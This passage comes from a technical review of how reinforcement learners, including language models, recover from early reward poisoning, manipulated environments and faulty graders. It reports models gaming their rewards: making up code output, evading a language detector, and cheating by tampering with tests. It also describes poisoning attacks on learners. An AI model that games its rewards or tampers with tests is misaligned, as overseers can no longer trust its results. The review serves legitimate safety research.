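| 128 | 149 | 584 |
| 256 | 39 | 520 |

At the usual one update per step, resets lowered the average score, although the uncertainty ranges overlap. With more updates per step, they prevented a collapse. Ordinary regularisation, which penalises large weights, did not work as a replacement for resets. Nikishin and colleagues repeated their priming experiment with 11 strengths of this penalty, and the learner did not recover at any of them.

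Performance drops after each reset because the new network acts before it has learned anything. *AltNet* (Maheshwari, Raisbeck and da Silva, 2026) avoids this by training two networks on one shared buffer. One acts while the other only learns. At each reset, the acting network's weights are reset and the two networks switch roles. With one update per step, the resets happen every 100,000 steps.

They tested the method with SAC on four simulated robots at one and four updates per step. Averaged over training, its reward was about 38 per cent higher than that of plain SAC and 12 per cent higher than that of SAC with standard resets. A version with two smaller networks, which together had as many weights as one SAC network, did about equally well, so the extra capacity does not explain the gain.

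AltNet also worked with PPO, which keeps no replay buffer. On the four-legged Ant, it reached nearly twice the score of plain PPO over 10 million steps, while standard resets made PPO collapse. The idle network could still learn from what the active one was doing, but this could be a weakness after an early manipulation, because if the active network never tries the better route, the idle one gets no data about it. With standard resets, the untrained network's poor first actions provide some accidental exploration. AltNet removes this exploration, though nobody has tested whether that matters.

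*Calibrated Partial Resets* avoids the drop in a different way. McCutcheon, Chatzaroulas and Fallah (2026), in *Calibrated Partial Resets*, argue that fully reinitialising a unit changes the network too abruptly. At intervals, their method moves each unit's incoming weights part of the way towards new random values and shrinks its outgoing weights by the same fraction:

r = ρ × min(1, 2 / (1 + exp(κ(u − 1))))

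Here u is the unit's usefulness, measured by the size of its error signal relative to the average in its layer. The largest fraction allowed is ρ, and κ is 16 in all the experiments. A unit of average or below-average usefulness moves by the full fraction ρ. A unit 10 per cent above the average moves by about a third of ρ, and one 20 per cent above it by about 8 per cent of ρ.

Their main test ran PPO on Ant for 400 million steps and changed the floor's friction every 20 million. They counted a collapse whenever the score fell by at least 8,000 from an earlier peak and stayed down for 4 million steps. Over 15 random seeds, theirs was the only method without a collapse. With the threshold for the drop set at 4,000, plain training and all the methods that fully reset units collapsed in more than 40 per cent of runs. With it set at 10,000, two rival methods had no collapses either.

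This experiment resembles recovery from a manipulated layout more closely than most do, since the old conditions end and the learner has to adapt to new ones. But only the condition of its network could have kept the learner on a bad policy. McCutcheon and colleagues also did not compare the learner with one trained only under the later conditions, so the experiment does not measure entrenchment.

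### False data that outlive the network

Resets work because the learner can relearn quickly from its buffer. When Nikishin and colleagues emptied DrQ's buffer at every reset, the learner had to start almost from scratch. Maheshwari and colleagues found a milder effect with AltNet, whose performance declined noticeably when they reduced its buffer from a million transitions to 400,000, discarding the oldest first. But a buffer that keeps every transition also retains the false rewards from an early manipulation.

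Suppose the buffer holds 1,000 visits to route A, each with its true reward of 0.5, and 20 visits to route B, each with a false reward of 0. A new network that fits these data perfectly will rate A at 0.5 and B at 0, just as the old one did. If it then collects true rewards of 1 on B and rates each route by the average of all its stored rewards, it needs more than 20 new visits to rate B above A. The learner with a table and a learning rate of 0.1 needed only seven, because it gives older rewards less weight.

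How a designer should treat the buffer depends on what the manipulation changed. If it only narrowed the starting states, the stored transitions are accurate and worth keeping, although they cover too little of the task. If it changed the rewards, a designer who has the true reward function can recalculate the stored rewards and keep the rest of the data. If it changed the layout, the transitions are false, and the designer has to reduce their influence or delete them.

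A moderate option is to train less often on old data. Wu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *The Rank and Gradient Lost in Non-Stationarity*, choose each stored transition with a probability proportional to

w = max(w_min, 1 − age/T)

where the age is the number of steps since the learner collected the transition, T sets how fast the weight falls, and w_min keeps it from reaching zero. They argue that in a buffer of k episodes, the newest one contributes only a fraction 1/k of the change in what the network has to fit, so the learning signal from new experience fades. Their method improved interquartile mean scores by 13.7 to 30.1 per cent across several algorithms and tasks. Giving older data more weight instead of less made learning worse than treating all data equally.

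The next table shows how this would affect a manipulation of the first 10,000 transitions. The age weighting uses illustrative values of T = 50,000 and w_min = 0.1.

| Share of training data from the manipulated period | At step 20,000 | At step 100,000 | At step 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep everything, equal weights | 50% | 10% | 1% |
| Keep everything, weight by age | 44% | 3.3% | 0.8% |
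| Keep only the newest 50,000 | 50% | 0 | 0 |

Age weighting helps most in the middle of the run. Soon after the manipulation, the false data are still too recent to lose much weight, and much later almost everything in the buffer has the minimum weight. None of the three methods removes the false data quickly, and the exploration rate may decay in the meantime.

These shares are averages over the whole buffer. In states the learner has since abandoned, all the stored data may come from the manipulated period, even if that period accounts for only a small share of the buffer. Lowering the weight of those data then makes little difference, because there are no newer data from those states to outweigh them.

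Resets alone do not correct the imbalance either. *A Forget-and-Grow Strategy for Deep Reinforcement Learning Scaling in Continuous Control* (2025) reports that, in a small experiment, SAC still overfitted to early data after several resets because old transitions continued to dominate its training. It recommends reducing the influence of old data as well as using resets. In preliminary tests in *When Does Non-Uniform Replay Matter in Reinforcement Learning?* (2026), deleting the oldest data first worked at least as well as choosing what to delete by its estimated value or novelty.

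*Characterizing Replay Retention Under Dynamics Shift in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) offers the most relevant comparison. It changes how the simulated world behaves partway through training. After a permanent change, keeping only the newest 10,000 transitions helped. A random sample of 10,000 from the whole history did worse than ordinary replay, so the benefit came from recent data rather than less data. But when the old conditions returned, deleting the data once left a learner about 175 points below one that had kept its data.

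Ending a manipulation for good is a permanent change, so this result favours deletion. However, these learners build a model of their environment, and the size of the benefit depended on the learning algorithm. A designer who suspects the manipulation has ended but is unsure when would also risk deleting good experience.

Compressing old data could make the problem worse. *Endpoint Replay* (2026) keeps a small buffer of recent transitions and a summary of older ones, in which each entry adds up the rewards from several steps. With ten steps per entry, one false reward could affect up to ten entries, and the designer could no longer correct it separately.

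For a known early manipulation of the layout, the most promising treatment is probably to delete the affected data once, reset the network once and temporarily raise ε. If the manipulation affected 10,000 of 200,000 stored transitions, this would delete 5 per cent of the data, far less than emptying the buffer at every reset. Some evidence supports each step, but none of these studies tested the combination, and none gave a learner false early rewards and then compared keeping, down-weighting and deleting them.

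### Filtering out corrupted episodes

If nobody knows which data are false, the learner can try to identify them itself. In *Robust Policy Gradient against Strong Data Corruption*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021) consider an attacker who can change the rewards and next states at will in a fraction q of all episodes. They first prove that no algorithm can fully withstand this. For every algorithm there is a task on which, with a probability of at least 1/4, it falls more than q/(2(1 − γ)) short of the best policy's value, even with unlimited data. If q is 1 per cent and γ is 0.99, that shortfall is 0.5 on a scale where the best possible value is 100.

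Filtered policy gradient is a version of the natural policy gradient. In each iteration, the learner collects a batch of episodes and fits a linear formula that predicts returns from features of the states and actions. It then updates the policy towards actions with high predicted returns. One enormous false reward can distort the formula, so the filter measures how far and in which direction each episode would shift the fit. If these shifts vary too much along some direction, the filter removes the most extreme episodes and refits the formula until the variation is small.

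Zhang and colleagues prove that the filtered learner's shortfall is at most of order q^(1/4), however large the false rewards are. They also prove that if the false rewards stay between 0 and 1, the ordinary natural policy gradient has a shortfall of at most order √q without a filter. If q is 1 per cent, these bounds are about 0.32 and 0.1, ignoring constants. The filtered learner's bound is weaker because it also covers attackers who can give false rewards of any size.

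A neural version of the filtering method was tested on six simulated robots, against an attacker that reversed the rewards in 1 per cent of episodes and multiplied them by up to 64. The standard algorithm, TRPO, failed on all six, and under a stronger attack it trained the HalfCheetah robot to run backwards. The filtered version did about as well as TRPO did without an attack. On the humanoid, TRPO also withstood the attack without a filter when the multiplier was 4 or less, as the theory for small false rewards suggests.

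This kind of filter has trouble with early manipulation because it compares episodes within the same batch. If every episode in the first batches has the same false bonus, none of them stands out. The proof also requires the corrupted share of each batch to stay below a fixed threshold.

For false rewards between 0 and 1, though, the proof for the ordinary natural policy gradient bounds the damage by adding up the batches, each in proportion to the square root of its corrupted share. If 1 per cent of the episodes in every batch are corrupt, the square roots average 0.1. If the attacker instead corrupts all the episodes in the first 1 per cent of batches and then stops, they average 0.01. The bound on damage is therefore ten times lower for the early attack, and the learner can't stay on a clearly worse policy for the rest of a long run.

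This does not contradict the proofs by Mei and colleagues that a natural policy gradient learner can settle permanently on the worst action, because the learner gets its data differently. In those proofs, it samples only from its own policy, so once it is nearly certain to choose route A, it stops collecting data on B. Zhang and colleagues assume that episodes can start from a fixed distribution over both states and first actions, which the policy cannot change. As with exploring starts, the learner keeps receiving data on B however strongly its policy favours A.

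The quality of that distribution enters the bound through a number κ, which extends the mismatch coefficient D to first actions. In a task with a table of states and actions, κ is the largest value of

(share of time the best policy spends in the state) / (number of actions × probability of starting with that state and action)

In the two-route example, κ is 1 if half of the episodes start with each route. If only 1 per cent start with B, κ is 50, and because the bound grows with √κ, the guarantee becomes about seven times weaker. Like D, κ is infinite if no episode starts with B. Someone who narrows the starting states therefore undermines the assumption that the robustness depends on.

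Zhang and colleagues also analyse a version that does its own search for neglected states and does not need good starts. Its shortfall is of order d² × q^(1/7), where d is the number of features. Even without d², q would have to be one in ten million to bring the shortfall down to order 0.1.

Other guarantees also reduce performance. *Multi-level Certified Defense Against Poisoning Attacks in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) adds random noise during training on a fixed dataset so that a minimum reward can be calculated for a given number of altered records. Without an attack, the noise lowered the HalfCheetah score from 96.5 to between 90.5 and 83.4, depending on the amount added.

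### Recovering after training

A policy trained in a manipulated environment might still be repairable before use. *Policy Resilience to Environment Poisoning Attacks on Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Qu and Rabinovich, 2023) addresses attacks that change physical properties of the training environment, such as the slope of the ground or the length of a pole. Several separate learners help a central server train a model that predicts the next state and can adapt quickly to a new environment with the same basic structure.

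Before deployment, a learner collects a few episodes in the real environment and adapts this model to them. It then corrects its policy on simulated experience from the model. In a five-by-five grid with hills, a poisoned learner recovered after two real episodes, but a learner that had to build its own model from the same two episodes did not.

The method still worked, though slightly less well, when all ten learners contributing to the server's model had trained in poisoned environments. A simpler way of combining their models failed completely in that test. Xu and colleagues explain that their server learns how to adapt to an environment rather than learning one average description of all of them. But the method assumes that nobody tampers with the server. It also assumes that the learner knows the true reward function, so it offers no protection against false rewards.

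Some learners adapt without changing their weights. A decision-pretrained transformer trains on many tasks to predict the best action from a record of recent actions and rewards, called its context. On a new task, it learns only by adding to this record. *Robust In-Context Reinforcement Learning Under Reward Poisoning Attacks* (Sasnauskas, Yalın and Radanović, 2026) describes training such a model alongside attackers that learned to mislead it. In the main test, the model had 500 steps to find the best of five arms while an attacker altered the reward in 40 per cent of the steps.

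| Learner | Regret under an attack designed for the hardened model | Regret without an attack |
|---|---|---|
| Hardened transformer | 24.2 | 13.0 |
| Ordinary transformer | 63.6 | 11.5 |
| Upper-confidence-bound learner with protection against corruption | 86.0 | 15.8 |
| Thompson sampling (a standard bandit algorithm) | 106.3 | 8.7 |

The hardened model did far better than the ordinary one under attack and slightly worse without an attack. The gap without an attack was larger in a grid with goals worth 1 and 2, where the hardened model's reward was about 13 per cent below the ordinary model's. Its protection also depended on the kind of attacker it had trained against. When the attacker could adapt to the learner's earlier choices, the model's regret rose to 88.1. Training against such attackers reduced that regret to 37.1 but raised the regret without an attack to 21.3.

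The training requires the correct action for every practice task, which designers often do not have. The attacks lasted for the whole episode, so Sasnauskas and colleagues did not test recovery from a few false rewards at the start. Such rewards would remain in the context, much as they remain in a replay buffer. Because the weights do not change, clearing the context would remove their effect completely, but it would also erase everything else the model had learned about the task.

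### Checks before and during training

These mechanisms suggest several easy checks, although none of the studies measured how often they would catch a manipulation. The simplest is to record where episodes start and compare this with the intended distribution. If the five cells of the corridor should be equally likely, five starts in a row in cell 1 would happen by chance only about once in 3,000 tries. Rare starts take longer to check, since a state that should begin 1 per cent of episodes must be absent from about 460 before its absence is suspicious. The designer should also check how episodes end and whether the time limit leaves enough steps to reach every known goal. If an outside supplier controls the simulator, the record has to include more than the supplier's description of the starting state.

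A second check is to train another learner from different starting states, then evaluate both policies from the task's usual start with the task's own reward. In the corridor, a learner that always started in cell 1 will probably earn 0.5 from that cell, while one that started in every cell can earn 0.66. The designer can then see that a better policy than the first learner's exists, even without knowing the best one.

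The designer can also make the learner retry actions it has abandoned and compare the results with its estimates. In the two-route example, a single forced visit to B returns 1, while the learner's estimate is 0. If rewards have a standard deviation of 1, about 16 visits are enough to distinguish an average of 1 from 0.5 with reasonable confidence.

Such a test can miss a mistake that involves several choices. If the designer forces one step right from cell 1 of the corridor and then lets the learner continue, the learner walks back to the near goal and earns 0.405, which matches its estimate. The estimate is correct for the learner's current policy, so the test doesn't show that the policy is bad. Forcing a step right from cell 5 reveals the better goal immediately, so the designer should repeat the test from states that the learner rarely visits.

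If a designer runs these checks while exploration and the learning rate are still high, the learner can repair most problems itself. Delaying the planned reductions in both until the learner passes the checks is safer than checking only the finished policy.

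## Evidence from reinforcement learning of language models

A language model already has strong habits when it receives its first reward in reinforcement learning, because it has been pretrained to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a vast amount of text. A robot controller, by contrast, usually starts training with more or less random behaviour. For a language model, an episode begins with a prompt, sometimes with files and software tools, and each token the model writes is an action. The start-state distribution is the mix of prompts the designer chose for training.

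In many of these experiments, a grader gives each finished answer a reward of 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is not. A common algorithm, GRPO, samples a group of answers to the same prompt and gives each one an advantage:

A = (reward − group average) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

The model then becomes more likely to give answers with a positive advantage. If one answer in eight is correct, its advantage is 2.65, whereas if four are correct, each correct answer has an advantage of 1. Rare successes are therefore strongly reinforced, but only when the model produces them. A method that the model uses 1 per cent of the time appears in about 8 per cent of groups of eight answers. If every answer in a group gets the same reward, all the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from that prompt.

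Pretraining can compensate for a very narrow set of starting states. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model, on a single problem with its correct answer. Its accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, rose by 26.0 percentage points, compared with 29.1 after training on the full dataset. Training on a single problem often failed with other families of models.

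A model's initial accuracy poorly predicts how accurate it can become through training. Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, compared two saved versions of the model OLMo-2 that both solved 3.5 per cent of a set of arithmetic problems. After the same training with correct rewards, one reached 8.5 per cent in its best run and the other 55 per cent.

### How quickly the answers narrow

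Entropy measures how varied a model's output is. It is high when the model spreads probability over many possible next tokens, and near zero when one token gets almost all of it. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, trained 11 models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters on mathematics and programming. On average, 73 per cent of the fall in entropy and 76 per cent of the gain in accuracy came in the first 200 of 2,400 updates. More than 90 per cent of each change had occurred by update 800.

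Entropy falls when the reward favours responses the model already gives most often. Suppose a model solves a problem by algebra 90 per cent of the time and by drawing a diagram 10 per cent of the time, which gives an entropy of 0.33. Entropy falls to 0.20 if rewards raise the share of algebra to 95 per cent, but rises to 0.50 if they raise the share of diagrams to 20 per cent. A pretrained model's most likely answers tend to be its better ones, so even correct rewards mostly make those answers more likely.

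Cui and colleagues found that accuracy R and entropy H closely followed the curve

R = −a exp(H) + b

where a and b depend on the model and the data. When entropy reaches zero, accuracy reaches its ceiling of b − a. To raise that ceiling, they restricted updates to the tokens that contribute most to the fall in entropy. According to verl's *Recipe*, part of the documentation of a training library, the better of their two methods raised the average score of a 32-billion-parameter model from 45.8 to 52.2. The gain for a 7-billion-parameter model was only about 2 points.

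Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, dispute that accuracy depends on entropy in this way. In some of their runs with random rewards, entropy and accuracy rose together, and in another, entropy fell but accuracy did not improve. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) reports that entropy falls faster on prompts like those used in training than on other prompts. Average entropy across all prompts could therefore hide a severe loss of variety on some of them.

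When a model's answers become less varied, a bad habit is harder to correct because the model rarely produces alternatives. Cui and colleagues collected answers in batches of 4,096. An approach with a probability of one in a thousand appears about four times per batch, but one with a probability of one in a million appears about once every 244 batches. They observed the early loss of variety but did not manipulate it, so their runs do not show whether 200 faulty updates at the start would do more lasting harm than 200 later.

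### Resetting the reference policy

Designers can limit narrowing by penalising the model for moving away from a reference policy. As *Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models* (2026) sets out, the model then maximises

average reward − λ × KL(policy ‖ reference)

The KL term measures how far the model's probabilities are from those of the reference, usually the model just before reinforcement learning. The designer sets the strength of the penalty, λ. Cui et al. and Chen et al. both set λ to zero in their main experiments, so their models were not penalized for moving away from the reference.

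The penalty also slows useful change, so some designers periodically replace the reference with a more recent copy of the model, as in ProRL, a 2025 method for long training runs. Unlike a network reset, this replacement does not change the model's own weights.

The two-route example shows what such a reset could do after a faulty reward. The best policy under the penalty gives each answer a probability proportional to its reference probability multiplied by exp(reward/λ). Suppose the original reference chooses routes A and B equally often, λ is 0.1, and a fault makes B return 0 instead of 1, while A correctly returns 0.5. The best policy under the fault chooses B only 0.7 per cent of the time. If the designer then corrects the reward and keeps the original reference, the best policy chooses B 99.3 per cent of the time.

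If the designer instead makes the damaged policy the new reference just before correcting the reward, the best policy chooses B only 50 per cent of the time, because the fault is now part of the training objective. Resetting the reference again after the model has adapted to the corrected reward restores the figure to 99.3 per cent. A designer who discovers a fault should therefore return to a reference from before the fault began. These results are calculated, and none of the experiments described here tests them on a language model.

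### Random and wrong rewards

Shao and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with rewards that carried little or no information about which answers were right.

| What earned a reward | Gain on MATH-500, in points |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The model's own most common answer | 27.1 |
| A wrong answer that the model often gave | 24.1 |
| Chance, with a probability of one half | 21.4 |
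| Any answer inside a box | 13.8 |

These gains mostly appeared within 50 updates. They were much smaller on problems written after the model's pretraining, where the uninformative rewards changed accuracy by −0.4 to 4.5 points. Llama and OLMo models mostly gained little from such rewards or got worse.

Shao and colleagues traced part of the effect to the model's habit of writing Python code while reasoning, although it could not run the code. Before training, 65 per cent of its answers contained code, and 60.9 per cent of those were correct, compared with 28.0 per cent of the rest. With any of the uninformative rewards, the share of answers containing code rose to about 90 per cent or more. But if the accuracy of each kind of answer had stayed the same, even a rise to 100 per cent would have lifted overall accuracy only from 49.4 to 60.9 per cent. That increase is about half the gain from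 random rewards, so something else must have changed too.

Researchers disagree about how random rewards can help. A later version of *Spurious Rewards* attributes the effect to clipping, a rule that limits how much one update can change a token's probability. With a typical limit of 20 per cent, a probability of 0.5 can rise to 0.6, but one of 0.01 can rise only to 0.012. Random rewards could therefore favour what the model already tends to do. But Chen and colleagues found that clipping affected at most 0.2 per cent of tokens in this model, and that accuracy often improved even without it.

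They propose instead that random rewards do less damage to stronger models. In a group of G answers of which n are correct, random rewards reduce the correct answers' total advantage by an average of n(G − n)/G (before dividing by the standard deviation). For 16 answers, the loss is 4 if 8 are correct and 1.75 if 14 are. But it is also 1.75 if only 2 are correct, and in every case the correct answers are left with an average advantage of zero. The formula can help explain why strong models train more steadily, but not why they improve.

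Others question the measurements. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) attributes the gains to the model's recall of test problems it saw in pretraining. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, cites a test in which Qwen2.5-Math-7B received the first 60 per cent of each MATH-500 problem and reconstructed the rest for 54.6 per cent of them, compared with 3.8 per cent for a Llama model. Memorisation can't be the whole explanation, because Mao and colleagues found gains on newly generated problems.

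The starting score is also in doubt. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that a trained model should at least beat the score the original model gets with a few worked examples in its prompt. *Spurious Rewards*, Graphcore Research's summary of the debate, puts the baseline at 64.3 per cent rather than 49.4. If that baseline and the final scores are right, the gain from random rewards falls from 21.4 points to 6.5.

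The clearest evidence that a model's existing habits matter comes from an experiment by Mao and colleagues. They took one copy of OLMo-2 from the end of general pretraining and another from slightly later, after training on more specialised data had begun. They then trained both copies on the same stored answers with the same random rewards, in 16 runs each.

| Source of the answers | Model in training | Accuracy before | Average gain | Best final accuracy |
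|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier copy | Earlier copy | 2.5% | 0.6 points | 9.5% |
| Earlier copy | Later copy | 13.5% | 4.5 points | 80.0% |
| Later copy | Earlier copy | 2.5% | 2.9 points | 14.0% |
| Later copy | Later copy | 13.5% | 13.7 points | 57.0% |

The later copy gained more on average from the same data, but much depended on luck. When it trained on the earlier copy's answers, one run gained 66.5 points, while the other 15 gained an average of only about 0.4. A few lucky rewards can apparently strengthen a useful habit enough to change the outcome of a run, and unlucky ones could presumably do the same for a harmful habit.

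### Graders with a consistent fault

Real graders often make the same mistake repeatedly, and a model can learn to exploit it. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, using sums with decimal numbers. They trained Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B for 500 steps with deliberately faulty graders. Both models started at about 20 per cent accuracy and reached about 90 per cent with a correct grader.

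Random grading mistakes only delayed learning. When the grader accepted any answer close enough to the right one, nearly every answer earned a reward by about step 50, so the advantages were nearly all zero and accuracy stopped improving at a mediocre level. A grader that accepted any answer containing the word "Certainly" also limited accuracy, while one that accepted any answer containing "python" reduced it almost to zero.

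The two words had different effects because each triggered a different behaviour. The model still did the arithmetic properly after "Certainly", but after "python" it wrote code that it could not run and made up the output. One word can trigger a whole pattern of behaviour in a pretrained model, whereas a learner in a tabular task may need several separate unlikely moves to reach a new course of action. Egashira and colleagues found that the damage depended on how often the model used a phrase before training, and on whether answers containing it were better or worse than average. When a phrase was rare and appeared in worse answers, the model tended to drop it before it could do harm.

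Wrongly rejecting good answers did less damage. When the grader rejected every answer in English, Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo filled its answers with repeated English words, which made the language detector misclassify them. Both models improved at the task after a delay.

This seems to contradict the two-route example, in which penalising the good route did more lasting harm than rewarding the bad one, but the conditions were different. The two-route example compared the harm that remained after the fault ended, while these graders stayed faulty throughout training, so rewards for bad answers kept misleading the model. The two-route learner also had only one good option, while the language models could avoid the penalty by giving the same correct answer in another form.

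### Correcting the reward partway through

Egashira and colleagues came close to testing a correction by alternating the faulty grader with a correct one. Using the correct grader at one step in ten was enough to overcome most of the harm in the runs that had stalled, but the runs that had collapsed needed it at every second step. Even then, the models usually kept the phrase that the faulty grader rewarded and combined it with correct reasoning, because the correct grader did not penalize the phrase.

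The faulty grader kept returning, so this was not a permanent correction, but we can estimate how training would begin after one. Each step used 64 problems with four answers to each. If all the problems are equally hard, about 38 of the 64 groups of answers would contain at least one correct answer at 20 per cent accuracy. Gupta and Joshi report an accuracy of 0.6 per cent after the "python" collapse, which would leave only one or two such groups. Training with a corrected grader would therefore have some correct answers to reinforce, but far fewer than with an untouched model. Recovery would probably be faster from a copy saved before the collapse.

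Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, changed the reward during training. At intervals, a language model looked for bad habits that the reward seemed to encourage and wrote penalties against them. The penalties suppressed habits that otherwise spread to most answers in clinical counselling and creative writing. Because the penalties actively discouraged the habits, the result does not show that the habits would fade if the designer only removed the reward for them.

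*What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide, describes a different repair. In its example, separate bonuses for good working habits kept the total reward rising while accuracy fell. Its fix is to give those bonuses only when the answer is correct. This closes the loophole, but a designer would still have to continue training the affected model to see whether the habits it has already learned go away.

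OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how its models began to mention goblins and gremlins in their metaphors. One cause was a reward for a "Nerdy" personality that users could select, which scored answers containing these words higher in 76.2 per cent of the datasets OpenAI checked. Responses with that personality made up 2.5 per cent of ChatGPT's responses but contained 66.7 per cent of the mentions of goblins, about 78 times the rate in other responses. During training, mentions also increased by nearly the same proportion in answers without the personality.

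OpenAI withdrew the personality in March 2026 and removed the reward, yet its next model, GPT-5.5, used the words more often than GPT-5.4 had. GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause, so this isn't clean evidence of a habit outlasting its reward. The model's fine-tuning data, the example answers it learned to imitate, also contained many of the words. OpenAI suggests that such data can create a loop, in which one model's rewarded answers become examples for later training. Like false rewards in a replay buffer, these examples can pass on a habit after the reward is gone, so OpenAI also filtered the training data.

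Contaminated examples can also prepare a model to exploit a faulty reward later. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which six models first imitated example solutions, 1.2 per cent of which cheated by tampering with the tests. Two of the six began cheating within 100 steps of reinforcement learning, and their real performance collapsed. Without the examples, two of eight models learned to cheat, but their performance only stopped improving. The tests remained open to tampering throughout, so the experiment did not measure what happens after the flaw is fixed.

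### Changing only the first part of training

None of the language-model experiments described here alters the reward for only the first steps of a run and then compares the result with an unaltered run. *Prior Action Control Causally Alters Language-Model Plasticity* comes closest, because it changed earlier rewards while keeping the data the same, but it measured how quickly the models learned later, not whether a bad policy persisted. It trained only some of the weights of two small Qwen3 models, which played button games.

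*When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?* (2026) saves the exact state of training partway through and continues from it several times, so that the runs share a history and differ only in later random choices. Researchers could use the same tools to test directly for entrenchment, by giving copies of a model different rewards for the first 200 updates and the same correct rewards and prompts afterwards.

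The fault in such a test would have to last long enough for the model to discover it. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi cite, models took 68 to 478 steps to start exploiting six of the eight biases planted in a grader, and never exploited the other two. In another, 5 of 10 runs collapsed, mostly because the model had settled on empty answers within about 170 steps. A fault that lasted only 50 steps might have no effect on one run and ruin another. Researchers would also need to test several kinds of model, since 44 of the 46 training studies in the survey used a Qwen model.

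### Whether larger models keep their ability to learn

Correcting the reward helps only if the model can still learn. Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026), in *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, tested whether size protects a language model from losing this ability, which is called plasticity loss. They trained models of eight sizes, from 5 million to 314 million parameters (not counting the parameters that represent individual tokens), to predict text in eight languages. The models trained on 5 billion tokens of each language in turn and repeated the cycle up to 48 times.

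After each cycle, the researchers trained a copy of the model on 5 billion tokens of Vietnamese, which was not one of the eight languages, and then discarded the copy. They measured plasticity by the total area under its error curve, which is smaller when a model learns faster. At first, practice in other languages helped the larger models learn Vietnamese, but every size eventually got worse at it. The decline began after the first cycle for the two smallest models and after the seventh for one with 83 million parameters. The number of 5-billion-token blocks before it began was roughly

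T = 0.000013 × P^0.83

where P is the number of parameters. Doubling a model's size therefore delays the decline by a factor of about 1.8 but doesn't prevent it. Extending the formula to a billion parameters puts the start of the decline at about 1.8 trillion tokens. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues note that this fits an earlier finding that models of that size were harder to fine-tune after more than 2 trillion tokens of pretraining. For 7 billion parameters, the formula gives about 9 trillion tokens, but that model would be 22 times larger than any they trained.

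Three small models trained on all eight languages mixed together also lost plasticity, so changing languages was not the only cause. The largest of the three lost it more slowly. Some models developed more inactive units, larger weights or abnormal attention patterns, but none of these signs reliably matched the decline.

These models learned to predict text and received no rewards, so applying the result to reinforcement learning is an extrapolation. A complete reinforcement learning run by Egashira and colleagues also involved far less training, generating at most 262 million tokens, about a twentieth of one language block. Gradual plasticity loss of this kind is therefore unlikely to explain why a model stays on a bad policy after a short run, unless pretraining had already caused the loss. Nikishin and colleagues produced sudden damage without a long run by training heavily on 100 samples,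 but their network was small and had no pretraining.
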